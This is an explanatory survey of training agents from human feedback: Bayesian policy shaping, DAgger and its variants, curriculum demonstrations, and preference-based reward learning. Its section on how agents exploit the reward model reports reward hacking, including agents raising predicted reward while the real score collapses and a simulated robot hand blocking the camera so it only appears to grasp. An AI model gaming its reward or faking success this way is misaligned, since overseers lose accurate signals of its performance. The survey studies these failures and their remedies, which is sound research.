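Let C be the probability that a label is correct. An action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, and before any labels it was as likely to be right as wrong. If the action is right, these labels have probability Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is wrong, they have probability (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two. The factors they share cancel, so only the net number of approvals, D = r − w, matters:

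P(right) = Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

For a teacher who is right 80% of the time and two net approvals, this value is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Three approvals and one disapproval give the same value. If C, the probability that the teacher is right, is 0.5, the value is always 0.5, and the agent learns nothing from the teacher.

The agent also estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be best. Griffith and colleagues did this with Bayesian Q-learning, which tracks how uncertain each value estimate is. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1.

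Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the teacher has given feedback only twice, approving right both times. If the agent's own experience indicates a 70% chance that left is better, it goes right with probability 0.87. If more play raises that chance to 99%, the probability of going right falls to 0.14. The teacher's influence fades without a preset schedule because the agent's own evidence comes to outweigh the teacher's feedback.

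If the designer overestimates the teacher's accuracy, the agent gives the teacher's feedback too much weight. With an assumed accuracy of 0.95, two approvals of going right make the agent 99.7% sure of that action from feedback alone, instead of 94%. It then chooses right with probability 0.78, even though its own experience makes it 99% confident in left. With an assumed accuracy of 1, no amount of experience short of certainty could change its choice.

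In the experiments, Pac-Man had a 5-by-5 board with two pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had to cross a 4-by-4 board with two cars and two water hazards. A scripted teacher labeled the actions, and each agent played 300 games. The table gives the gain in total reward over an agent without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Each cell lists Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

| Teacher | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Feedback as reward | Control sharing |
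|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| Labels every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 | −2.87 / −0.32 |
| Labels one action in ten, always right | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Labels half the actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.18 / 0.01 |

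Policy shaping was best in six of the eight tests and never did noticeably worse than the untaught agent. Control sharing, which had worked well for Knox and Stone, failed badly with an unreliable teacher because it sometimes relies entirely on the teacher's model for a decision. Treating feedback as reward produced the familiar loops. Pac-Man moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came near, and in Frogger the researchers had to reduce the reward for a "right" to a single point.

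The comparison favors policy shaping in one respect. Griffith and colleagues gave it the teacher's true accuracy, but they tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and then kept those settings. When they varied the size of the reward in action biasing, a reward of zero, which amounts to ignoring the feedback, worked best with the teacher who was 55% accurate.

Griffith and colleagues also tested policy shaping with wrong estimates of the accuracy of a teacher who was right 80% of the time. Assuming an accuracy of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. Assuming an accuracy of 1 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that overestimating can lead to a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare. They recommend overestimating slightly. That seems risky with a real teacher, because the method assumes that errors are random. If a teacher has misunderstood the game and approves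 of the same bad move ten times, an agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.8 will calculate odds of about a million to one that the move is right.

The scripted teacher also labeled actions without delay, and the researchers adjusted the games' rewards so that every state had only one best action. Policy shaping has since worked with less controlled input. In the experiment on silence, people judged the moves of a policy-shaping Pac-Man agent, which scored better than an agent without a teacher. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018) used language to help a policy-shaping agent in Frogger learn in unfamiliar environments, where it beat both Q-learning and basic policy shaping.

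### When to teach and when to stop

All of these methods work better with more feedback, but a teacher's time is limited. Knox and Stone expected teaching to help most at the beginning, when the agent knows least. To test this, they changed TAMER so that a teacher could step in at any point. The agent records how recently the teacher trained it in situations like the current one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies this by a constant to get β. The teacher's influence therefore rises in situations where they are teaching and fades in others.

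One of the researchers taught agents either from the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of learning alone. All the taught groups earned more than Sarsa, and early teaching gave the higher total. Knox and Stone then compared the groups over equal periods from the first taught episode. The agents that had first practised alone did better in three of four comparisons and equally well in the fourth, although they had fewer taught episodes. A teacher who arrives late should build on what the agent has learned instead of restarting it. However, with only three runs per group, none of these differences is statistically reliable.

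The agent can also decide when to ask for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), the agent asks only if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait after each one. As a starting point, the researchers suggest letting one to two typical episodes pass without improvement before the agent asks, and setting the wait between questions so that the agent stays within its limit.

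This rule, SPARQ, was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with an oracle in place of the human teacher.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ halved the number of questions without reducing success, but so did asking at random. The experiment therefore supports asking less often, but it doesn't show that SPARQ's choice of when to ask helps. The task may have been too short to reveal a difference, since even the agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that their rule will matter more in harder tasks, which they have not tested. They also write that their reward, which adds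 the teacher's feedback and subtracts a penalty for each question, follows the principles of potential-based shaping. But their formula does not require the feedback to be a difference of potentials, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping does not carry over.

Deciding when to stop is harder if the teacher's influence fades on a schedule, because the designer has to know in advance how long learning will take. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6-by-6 board with four cars and kept the settings from the small board. Policy shaping still helped, but the three methods with scheduled fading made almost no difference. Their influence would have needed to be stronger and fade more slowly, and the designer would have had to find the right settings by trial and error.

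### Guidance with stated uncertainty

A drawback of early advice is that advisers may not yet be sure of it. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let the adviser's uncertainty determine how far the advice changes the agent's initial policy. They tested this in Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent must cross the ice without falling into a hole and earns one point for reaching the goal. Before training, the adviser rates some cells from −2 to 2, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1.

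The method splits each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. A rating of −2 with u = 0.5 becomes 0 belief, 0.5 disbelief and 0.5 uncertainty. The method then combines these values with the agent's own probability of moving to the rated cell. That probability starts at 0.25 because there are four directions, and the rating lowers it to 0.16. With u = 0, the same rating lowers it to zero, so a confident but mistaken warning would rule out a safe cell.

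On a 12-by-12 map, agents trained for 10,000 episodes and could earn at most 10,000 points. An agent without advice earned 698 on average.

| Uncertainty u | Advice on 10% of cells | Advice on 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Confident advice on 5% of the map, about seven cells, took a few minutes to give and increased the agent's reward more than elevenfold. The gains were statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4. They were not significant at 0.6 and above, and neither was the difference between rating 10% and 5% of the cells. Dagenais and David conclude that unsure advisers should give less advice.

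The adviser in these tests was one of the researchers, who could see the whole map. The uncertainty was an experimental setting, not the adviser's real doubt, so the decline in the table shows the harm of giving too little weight to good advice. Stating uncertainty is mainly meant to limit the damage from bad advice, and testing that would require an adviser who is sometimes wrong and knows roughly how often.

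## Training by demonstration and correction

A teacher who plays well can demonstrate the game for the agent to copy. The agent then needs no approval or points, which helps when nobody can write down a score for the behavior they want. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda et al., 2024) gives the example of computer-controlled players that should seem realistic, a quality that no game measures. The paper comes from the game company Ubisoft, and Electronic Arts has also built tools on these methods.

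### Copying recorded play

The simplest method, behavioral cloning, treats imitation as supervised learning. The teacher plays, and a program records every state along with the action that the teacher took there. Training then adjusts the policy π to minimize

−Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a. The sum shrinks as the policy gives the teacher's actions higher probabilities.

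Supervised learning assumes that new examples will resemble those used in training. An agent that learns to drive by copying a teacher can break this assumption because, unlike a program that labels photographs, it affects what it sees next. If it steers slightly wrong, it ends up closer to the edge of the road than the teacher ever drove. It has no example to copy there, so it is more likely to err again and drift further.

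Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let every step cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each step off the road. J(π) is the expected total cost of the agent's policy, and J(π*) is the teacher's. If the agent deviates from the teacher with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, then

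J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the agent's extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10.

The expected loss can grow with the square of the episode length because a longer episode gives the agent more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect. Suppose the agent never recovers from a mistake. It has about a 10% chance of making one within 100 steps, and the mistake then ruins half the episode on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. Over 200 steps, the expected loss is about 18.8 steps, almost four times as much. An agent that always recovered at once would lose an average of only 0.1 steps in the shorter episode and 0.2 in the longer one.

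### DAgger: labels for the states the agent reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples by letting the agent make its mistakes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

1. Record the teacher playing, and train a first policy by behavioral cloning.
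2. Let the agent play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the teacher give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the teacher can also choose some of the moves, with a probability β that shrinks from round to round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better agent would never reach.

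Under certain assumptions, DAgger finds a policy with

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where the last term doesn't grow with T. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the main term is 0.1u, compared with 10 for cloning.

The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher plays on from there. If the teacher can always recover within three steps, u is about 3 and the term is 0.3. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as T, and the term is 10 again. DAgger therefore helps most in games where the teacher can recover quickly from a wrong action.

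For cloning, ε is the error rate in the teacher's states, whereas for DAgger it is the error rate of the best available policy in the states that the successive agents reached. Those states are more varied and probably harder to fit. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a training loss that is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss is strongly convex for the simple models that Ross and colleagues trained, but generally not for neural networks.

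Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated steering with a joystick, and the agent learned to choose a steering angle from a tiny version of the screen, five times per second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels. Behavioral cloning didn't improve with more laps because the person drove them all in much the same way. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of labels. An agent trained with an earlier iterative method still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The test conditions were favorable because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track and the agent had to learn only one track.

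In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. Agents trained by cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get over one from close up. Agents trained with DAgger met this situation and learned to escape it. They covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long, or 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect that the planner's help kept the data from filling up with scenes of Mario stuck in one place.

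### Letting the teacher take over

A planner can label any state, but a person steers partly by watching how the car responds. In DAgger without shared control, the person's steering has no effect on the car. If the car drifts left, a person steers right, sees no response and may steer harder. DAgger then records this exaggerated turn as the correct action. Sharing control doesn't solve the problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that switching randomly between the person and the learned policy feels like a delay in the controls, and that people who sense they have lost authority tend to overcorrect.

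*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) also describes this kind of labeling as prone to error, and suggests that ordinary demonstrations may work as well for highly expressive models, such as deep networks, if there is enough data. Biré and colleagues tried the labeling with people in a racing game and found it so unintuitive that they left the methods that depend on it out of their human experiment.

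HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the teacher take full control for as long as they want. The agent drives until the teacher sees it getting into danger. The teacher then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The method adds only the teacher's actions from these takeovers to the dataset and retrains the agent after each round.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and cloning on a simulated two-lane road, where the agent had to weave between parked cars about 30 meters apart. The agent received its position, heading, speed, and distances to the lane edges and the nearest cars, and set the steering angle and speed. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In DAgger, the person's share of control fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the last. The researchers tested every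 policy on the same eight arrangements of cars.

Agents trained with HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger, with fewer collisions and road departures. The DAgger agents became erratic in the later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues attribute to the person giving worse labels as they lost control. The methods were compared by number of labels, but 2,000 labels take longer to collect with HG-DAgger because the teacher also spends time watching the agent drive well, while DAgger gets a label at every step.

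The agent also learned to recognize risky situations. It consisted of several neural networks trained on the same task, and the researchers measured its doubt by how much the networks' outputs varied. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of the takeovers. The final agent had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer when started in states below this threshold, and 7.5 and 12.1 when started in states above it. The moments when a person chose to intervene therefore helped predict where the agent would fail.

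The team also tried the three methods in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned agent left the road six times in about a kilometer, the DAgger agent left it once, and the HG-DAgger agent stayed on it. This is too little driving to rank the methods with confidence.

### Agents that ask for help

HG-DAgger requires the teacher to watch constantly. Other variants let the agent decide when to call the teacher. Ensemble-DAgger calls the teacher when its networks disagree or when its action differs too much from the teacher's, but checking the second condition requires the teacher's action at every step. Lazy-DAgger, in its original form, trains a classifier to predict that difference instead. Both methods can call a human teacher at the wrong time, because the same person may reasonably choose different actions in the same state.

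RND-DAgger, a method by Biré and colleagues, hands control to the teacher only when the agent's state is unfamiliar. It trains one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, for the states in the dataset. The trained network is accurate for familiar states and inaccurate for new ones, so a large error triggers the handover. The teacher keeps control until the error has stayed low for a minimum number of steps, which prevents very short interventions.

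They tested it in a racing game and a 3D maze. The teacher was a previously trained agent in the racing game and a pathfinding program in the maze. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Method | Laps completed | Handovers in racing | Maze goals reached | Handovers in maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 88% | none | 37% | none |
| DAgger | 94% | not counted | 45% | not counted |
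| Lazy-DAgger | 94% | 3,437 | 58% | 1,238 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95% | 2,785 | 63% | 2,871 |
| RND-DAgger | 94% | 368 | 72% | 1,214 |

In racing, the methods drove about equally well, but RND-DAgger interrupted the teacher far less often. In a third task, however, where a simulated two-legged creature learned to run, RND-DAgger needed more than twice as many handovers as Lazy-DAgger. In racing with a human teacher, RND-DAgger did about as well as HG-DAgger for the same number of demonstrations. It took less of the person's time because the game could run at high speed until the agent needed help, but the person must then take control immediately, which could be difficult in a fast game.

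Unfamiliarity only roughly indicates danger, since an agent can keep making the same mistake in familiar states. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, a method that trains the agent to predict when the teacher would step in. AIM learns to assign values near −1 to the teacher's actions and near +1 to agent actions that differ clearly from them. It also passes these values back to earlier states, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. After two supervised episodes, the agent asks for help whenever the value is unusually high.

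In the driving simulator MetaDrive, where an agent must get through heavy traffic, AIM's agents completed 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for an uncertainty-based method called Thrifty-DAgger and 33% for cloning. The teacher, a trained neural network, completed 84%. In MiniGrid, a grid world with rooms and doors, AIM reached 63% and HG-DAgger 20%.

Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. For HG-DAgger, this included every step that the teacher watched, but for AIM it included only the supervised start and the steps after a call for help. AIM's agents therefore got 7,700 steps of driving in MetaDrive, while HG-DAgger's got 2,000. This count is fair if the teacher can do something else between calls, but AIM's advantage would be smaller if the teacher had to sit ready at the controls.

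### Learning from the moment of intervention

A takeover shows both what the teacher would do and that the teacher objected to what the agent was about to do. HG-DAgger does not use the objection. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses both. Its method, PPL, predicts the car's path over the next second if the agent keeps repeating its current action, and shows this path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the teacher takes over.

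The agent imitates the teacher's actions during a takeover, as usual. It also learns to prefer the teacher's action to its own in the current state and the next few predicted states, so it learns about the danger without reaching it. Looking only a step or two ahead misses many risky states. Looking too far ahead teaches the agent the wrong actions, because a turn that avoids an obstacle now may be useless half a second later. In MetaDrive, looking four steps ahead worked best.

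With human teachers using a gamepad, PPL's agents completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, about 12 minutes of training. The teachers controlled the car for 2,900 of those steps. The best competing method reached 46%, and an agent trained to copy 20,000 steps of human driving completed 0%. The human driver completed 95%.

The researchers then tested the method with parts removed, using a neural network as the teacher. The full version reached 81%, and imitating the takeovers alone reached 42%. Imitating both the takeovers and the teacher's action in the predicted states, without comparing that action with the agent's, reached only 36%. A likely reason is that the teacher's turn is often not quite right for a later state, but still better than driving on into the obstacle.

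Cai and colleagues assume that the teacher always knows the best correction. Cloning's score of zero suggests how much this kind of assumption can matter. In the AIM experiments, cloning from just 2,000 steps demonstrated by a neural network reached 33% in the same simulator. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but a network probably drives more consistently than a person, so results with scripted teachers may overstate how well imitation works.

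### What imitation leaves out

All these methods need a teacher who can play, and takeovers also require quick reactions. The guarantees for cloning and DAgger only limit how much worse the agent can be than the teacher, and nothing in the training pushes it to be better. Deep TAMER's teachers, by contrast, only had to recognize a good throw, so they were able to train Bowling agents that outscored them.

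The agent also copies the demonstrator's habits, which can be bad for a learner even when the demonstrator plays perfectly. In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020), Gros, Höller and colleagues studied Racetrack, a game in which a car accelerates from cell to cell on a grid and must reach the goal line without hitting a wall. A planner supplied the fastest possible moves. Agents cloned from the planner chose optimal moves more often than agents trained by DAgger or reinforcement learning, but they also crashed more. The fastest route passes close to the walls, so any mistake can cause a crash.

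Reinforcement learning produced slower but safer drivers. On a slippery road, where the car ignored one command in ten, they reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as DAgger's agents. But the reinforcement learning agents could practise on the slippery road, while the planner assumed a dry one. They also trained on 100,000 full episodes, while the cloned agents trained on about 100,000 labeled states. A human demonstrator can avoid part of the problem by leaving more room than necessary.

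Corrections also cluster around failures. In the racing game, RND-DAgger requested help mostly at difficult spots, such as the obstacle after a ramp. This makes good use of the teacher's time, but the data contain many rescues and little ordinary play, so HG-DAgger starts from normal demonstrations. The imbalance isn't always harmful. When Cai and colleagues trained new agents on only the demonstrations that AIM had requested, the agents did about as well as those trained on takeovers by a teacher who had watched throughout. A bigger drawback is that a teacher who steps in only to prevent crashes never corrects play that is safe but mediocre.

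### Reinforcement learning after imitation

If the game has a score, an agent can first imitate a teacher and then improve by trial and error. An untrained agent may never reach a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, but one that has learned to imitate the teacher reaches it at least sometimes. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever worked, including moves the teacher never made. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use the demonstrations. They can provide the starting policy, or they can stay in the agent's memory so that it keeps learning from them alongside its own experience.

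An algorithm called AWAC lets an agent learn from demonstrations but also depart from them. The agent imitates every action in memory, whether the teacher's or its own, with a weight of exp(A/λ). A is the action's advantage over the agent's usual behavior, and λ controls how strongly that advantage affects the weight. With λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. Once the agent can recognize the teacher's mistakes, it therefore copies them only weakly, and it can favor better actions it has found itself. However, someone must again supply a reward that describes the task.

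### Asking for demonstrations from easy to hard

In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) combined AWAC with a way of choosing which demonstrations to ask for. The agent gets one complete demonstration and first practises from a point near its end, where the goal is close. As it succeeds, the starting point moves back towards the beginning. The agent also asks for new demonstrations from other starting points, which become harder in the same way. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state.

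They first tested the method with demonstrations from one expert on four tasks for a simulated robot arm. When the task was to push a cube around an obstacle, the method reached a 100% success rate with ten demonstrations. EARLY, which requests demonstrations where the agent's value estimates are least certain, reached about 40%, and AWAC with ordinary recorded demonstrations reached about 30%.

Then 26 people taught the cube task with a joystick, half guided by the new method and half by EARLY. Each person gave ten successful demonstrations from starting points they chose, ten from points the agent requested, and ten more from points they chose. Finally, they taught a new version with an extra obstacle. The table gives medians.

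| Measure | Easy to hard | EARLY |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts during the agent's requests | 5 | 11 |
| Agent's success after the teacher's later choices | 90% | 0% |
| Improvement over the teacher's first choices | 15 points | 0 points |
| Agent's success on the new version | 45% | 0% |

The easy-to-hard group also needed about 60% less time to answer the agent's requests, partly because demonstrations that start near the goal are shorter and offer fewer chances to fail. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but many participants complained about the joystick, which may have hidden any difference.

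Hou and colleagues conclude that their method also made people better teachers. Eight of its 13 participants noticed that the requests became harder, and seven said they later chose their own starting points that way. Only one person in the other group worked out how EARLY chose its requests. But each group's demonstrations trained an agent that used that group's method, so the gap between 90% and 0% reflects the learning algorithm as well as the teaching. The 15-point improvement was measured within the same people, but some of it could come from practice with the joystick. The EARLY group practised too, but its agents mostly failed whatever their teachers did, so better teaching could hardly have shown up in the results. Training agents on both groups' demonstrations with the same algorithm would separate the effect of the teaching from that of the algorithm.

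## Training from comparisons between clips

It is almost impossible to demonstrate a backflip by steering a one-legged simulated robot with a joystick, and it isn't obvious how to write a score for a good one. But most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from such choices. Researchers had already tried it on small problems when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

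### The loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much reward as possible from a reward model.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's play. The teacher picks the better clip, calls a tie or skips the pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the teacher's choices, and the agent continues training on the updated model.

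The agent never receives the game's score. Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't use it.

Since the reward model scores every step, the teacher only has to see a small sample of them. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which would take more than 900 hours to watch at normal speed. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, which took roughly five hours and covered about 0.6% of those steps.

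### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into rewards, the method assumes that the teacher has a hidden reward in mind for each step and tends to prefer the clip with the higher total. Let R(A) and R(B) be the reward model's predictions, summed over clips A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison, gives the probability that the teacher prefers A:

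P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same probability. Chess's Elo system similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

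Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

−Σ [μ(A) log P(A) + μ(B) log P(B)]

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the teacher chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the teacher chose A and 1.31 if the teacher chose B. An unexpected choice also changes the model more, because the size of the adjustment depends on the gap between the prediction and the answer. That gap is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B.

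A single choice between clips doesn't show which step mattered, so the model has to infer this from many comparisons. For example, if people repeatedly choose other clips over similar ones in which a seeker enters an empty passage, the model can infer that entering the passage mattered.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. If the clips are equally long, adding 0.5 to the reward for every step doesn't change the predictions of which clip a person will prefer. But it would give the agent a reason to prolong the episode, as approval did in Knox and Stone's grid world. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because an ending can reveal what the task is.

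The assumption that people add up rewards is only approximately true. As *SP3O* (2026) points out, people also consider how good the agent's situation is at the end of a clip. Suppose clip B, whose rewards total 1, ends with the agent in a situation worth 2 points more than at the end of clip A. A teacher who takes this into account prefers A with a probability of only 0.27. Christiano and colleagues told their teachers to judge only what happened in the clip, which probably reduced this effect. *SP3O* instead adds the value of the last state and action to the formula.

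The reward model learns from totals over whole clips, but the agent uses its predictions for single steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch severely harms credit assignment, and they update the policy from the advantage of whole segments instead.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and gave them a short description of each task. For Atari, the contractors first played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing time for one training run.

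On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. A likely reason is that the reward model learned to reward behavior that usually leads to success, so agents got useful signals earlier.

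The Atari results varied more.

| Game | Learned reward compared with training on the score |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Equal or close, with 3,300 scripted comparisons |
| Seaquest | Slower, but nearly equal in the end with a scripted teacher |
| Q*bert | The same with a scripted teacher, but with people the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but never equal |
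| Enduro | Better with people |

In Enduro, a racing game, the score rewards overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards the car ahead, so the agent had something to learn from before it overtook anyone. It outperformed one learning algorithm trained on the score, but another, DQN, did about as well as the agent from the score alone. In Q*bert, very short clips may have been too confusing to judge. The results from human feedback come from a single run per game, so small differences mean little.

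The researchers then made the comparisons themselves to teach behaviors for which no score existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes of scenery confused it.

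Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons than from numerical scores. They trained one model on the exact total reward for each clip and another only on comparisons between clips. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that it was hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced all rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

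### How agents exploit the reward model

In one variation, the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips had taught the model only part of what makes good play. As the agent improved, it reached situations those clips had not covered, and nobody corrected the model's predictions there.

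An agent trained on an imperfect reward model tends to find the model's errors, because it searches for the behavior with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a hundred behaviors are equally good, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The behavior with the highest prediction is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. A better search over more behaviors increases this overestimate.

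In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed. The original agents, which had trained alongside the same models, did not persistently exploit them, because new comparisons penalized each exploit once it became common. A designer therefore cannot safely reuse a reward model for a new agent without collecting new comparisons.

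Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, and it also happens with handwritten rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as a bug that lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers fix a flawed reward by changing the reward, and usually fix a bug by changing the game. More comparisons can help with both if the teacher recognizes the exploit in a clip.

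Teachers can't always tell from a clip whether the agent has done the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, because the reward model was correctly predicting the teacher's mistaken judgement. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

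Teachers can also mislead the agent by trying to help. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. People had similarly rewarded progress in Enduro, but here the habit trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalized dying, which the game's score does not. Human comparisons gave clearly worse results than scripted ones in three of the nine games and better results in only one. Rewarding apparent progress is a form of reward shaping, but the Bradley-Terry formula does not provide the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping.

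A designer with a roughly correct reward function can use comparisons to repair it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell (2025) keeps the handwritten reward and learns a correction to add to it, since a bad reward function may need changes for only a few transitions between states. The theoretical guarantee, which covers a variant of the method in small environments, is about as good as that of earlier preference methods, so the practical case for repair depends on the handwritten reward being mostly right.

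### PEBBLE: more from each comparison

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person giving preferences conveys only a few hundred bits per hour. At four seconds per answer, a teacher makes 900 choices an hour, many of them predictable. Early choices are especially uninformative because a robot that moves at random mostly falls over, so both clips show it lying on the ground.

*PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a method that lets the agent explore before the teaching begins, with an automatic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent doesn't learn the task during this phase, but it produces a wider range of behavior, so the first clips the teacher compares show different behavior.

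PEBBLE also reuses the agent's old experience, whereas Christiano and colleagues' algorithms learned from recent play and then discarded it. PEBBLE stores every step and learns from it repeatedly, but the stored rewards came from earlier versions of the reward model and may be out of date. Suppose the model once gave a robot 0.2 for leaning backwards, and after further comparisons it gives −0.5. An agent that learned from the stored number would still be rewarded for leaning backwards, even though the teacher has since corrected this. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the rewards for all stored steps whenever the model changes, so new comparisons also affect what the agent learns from old experience.

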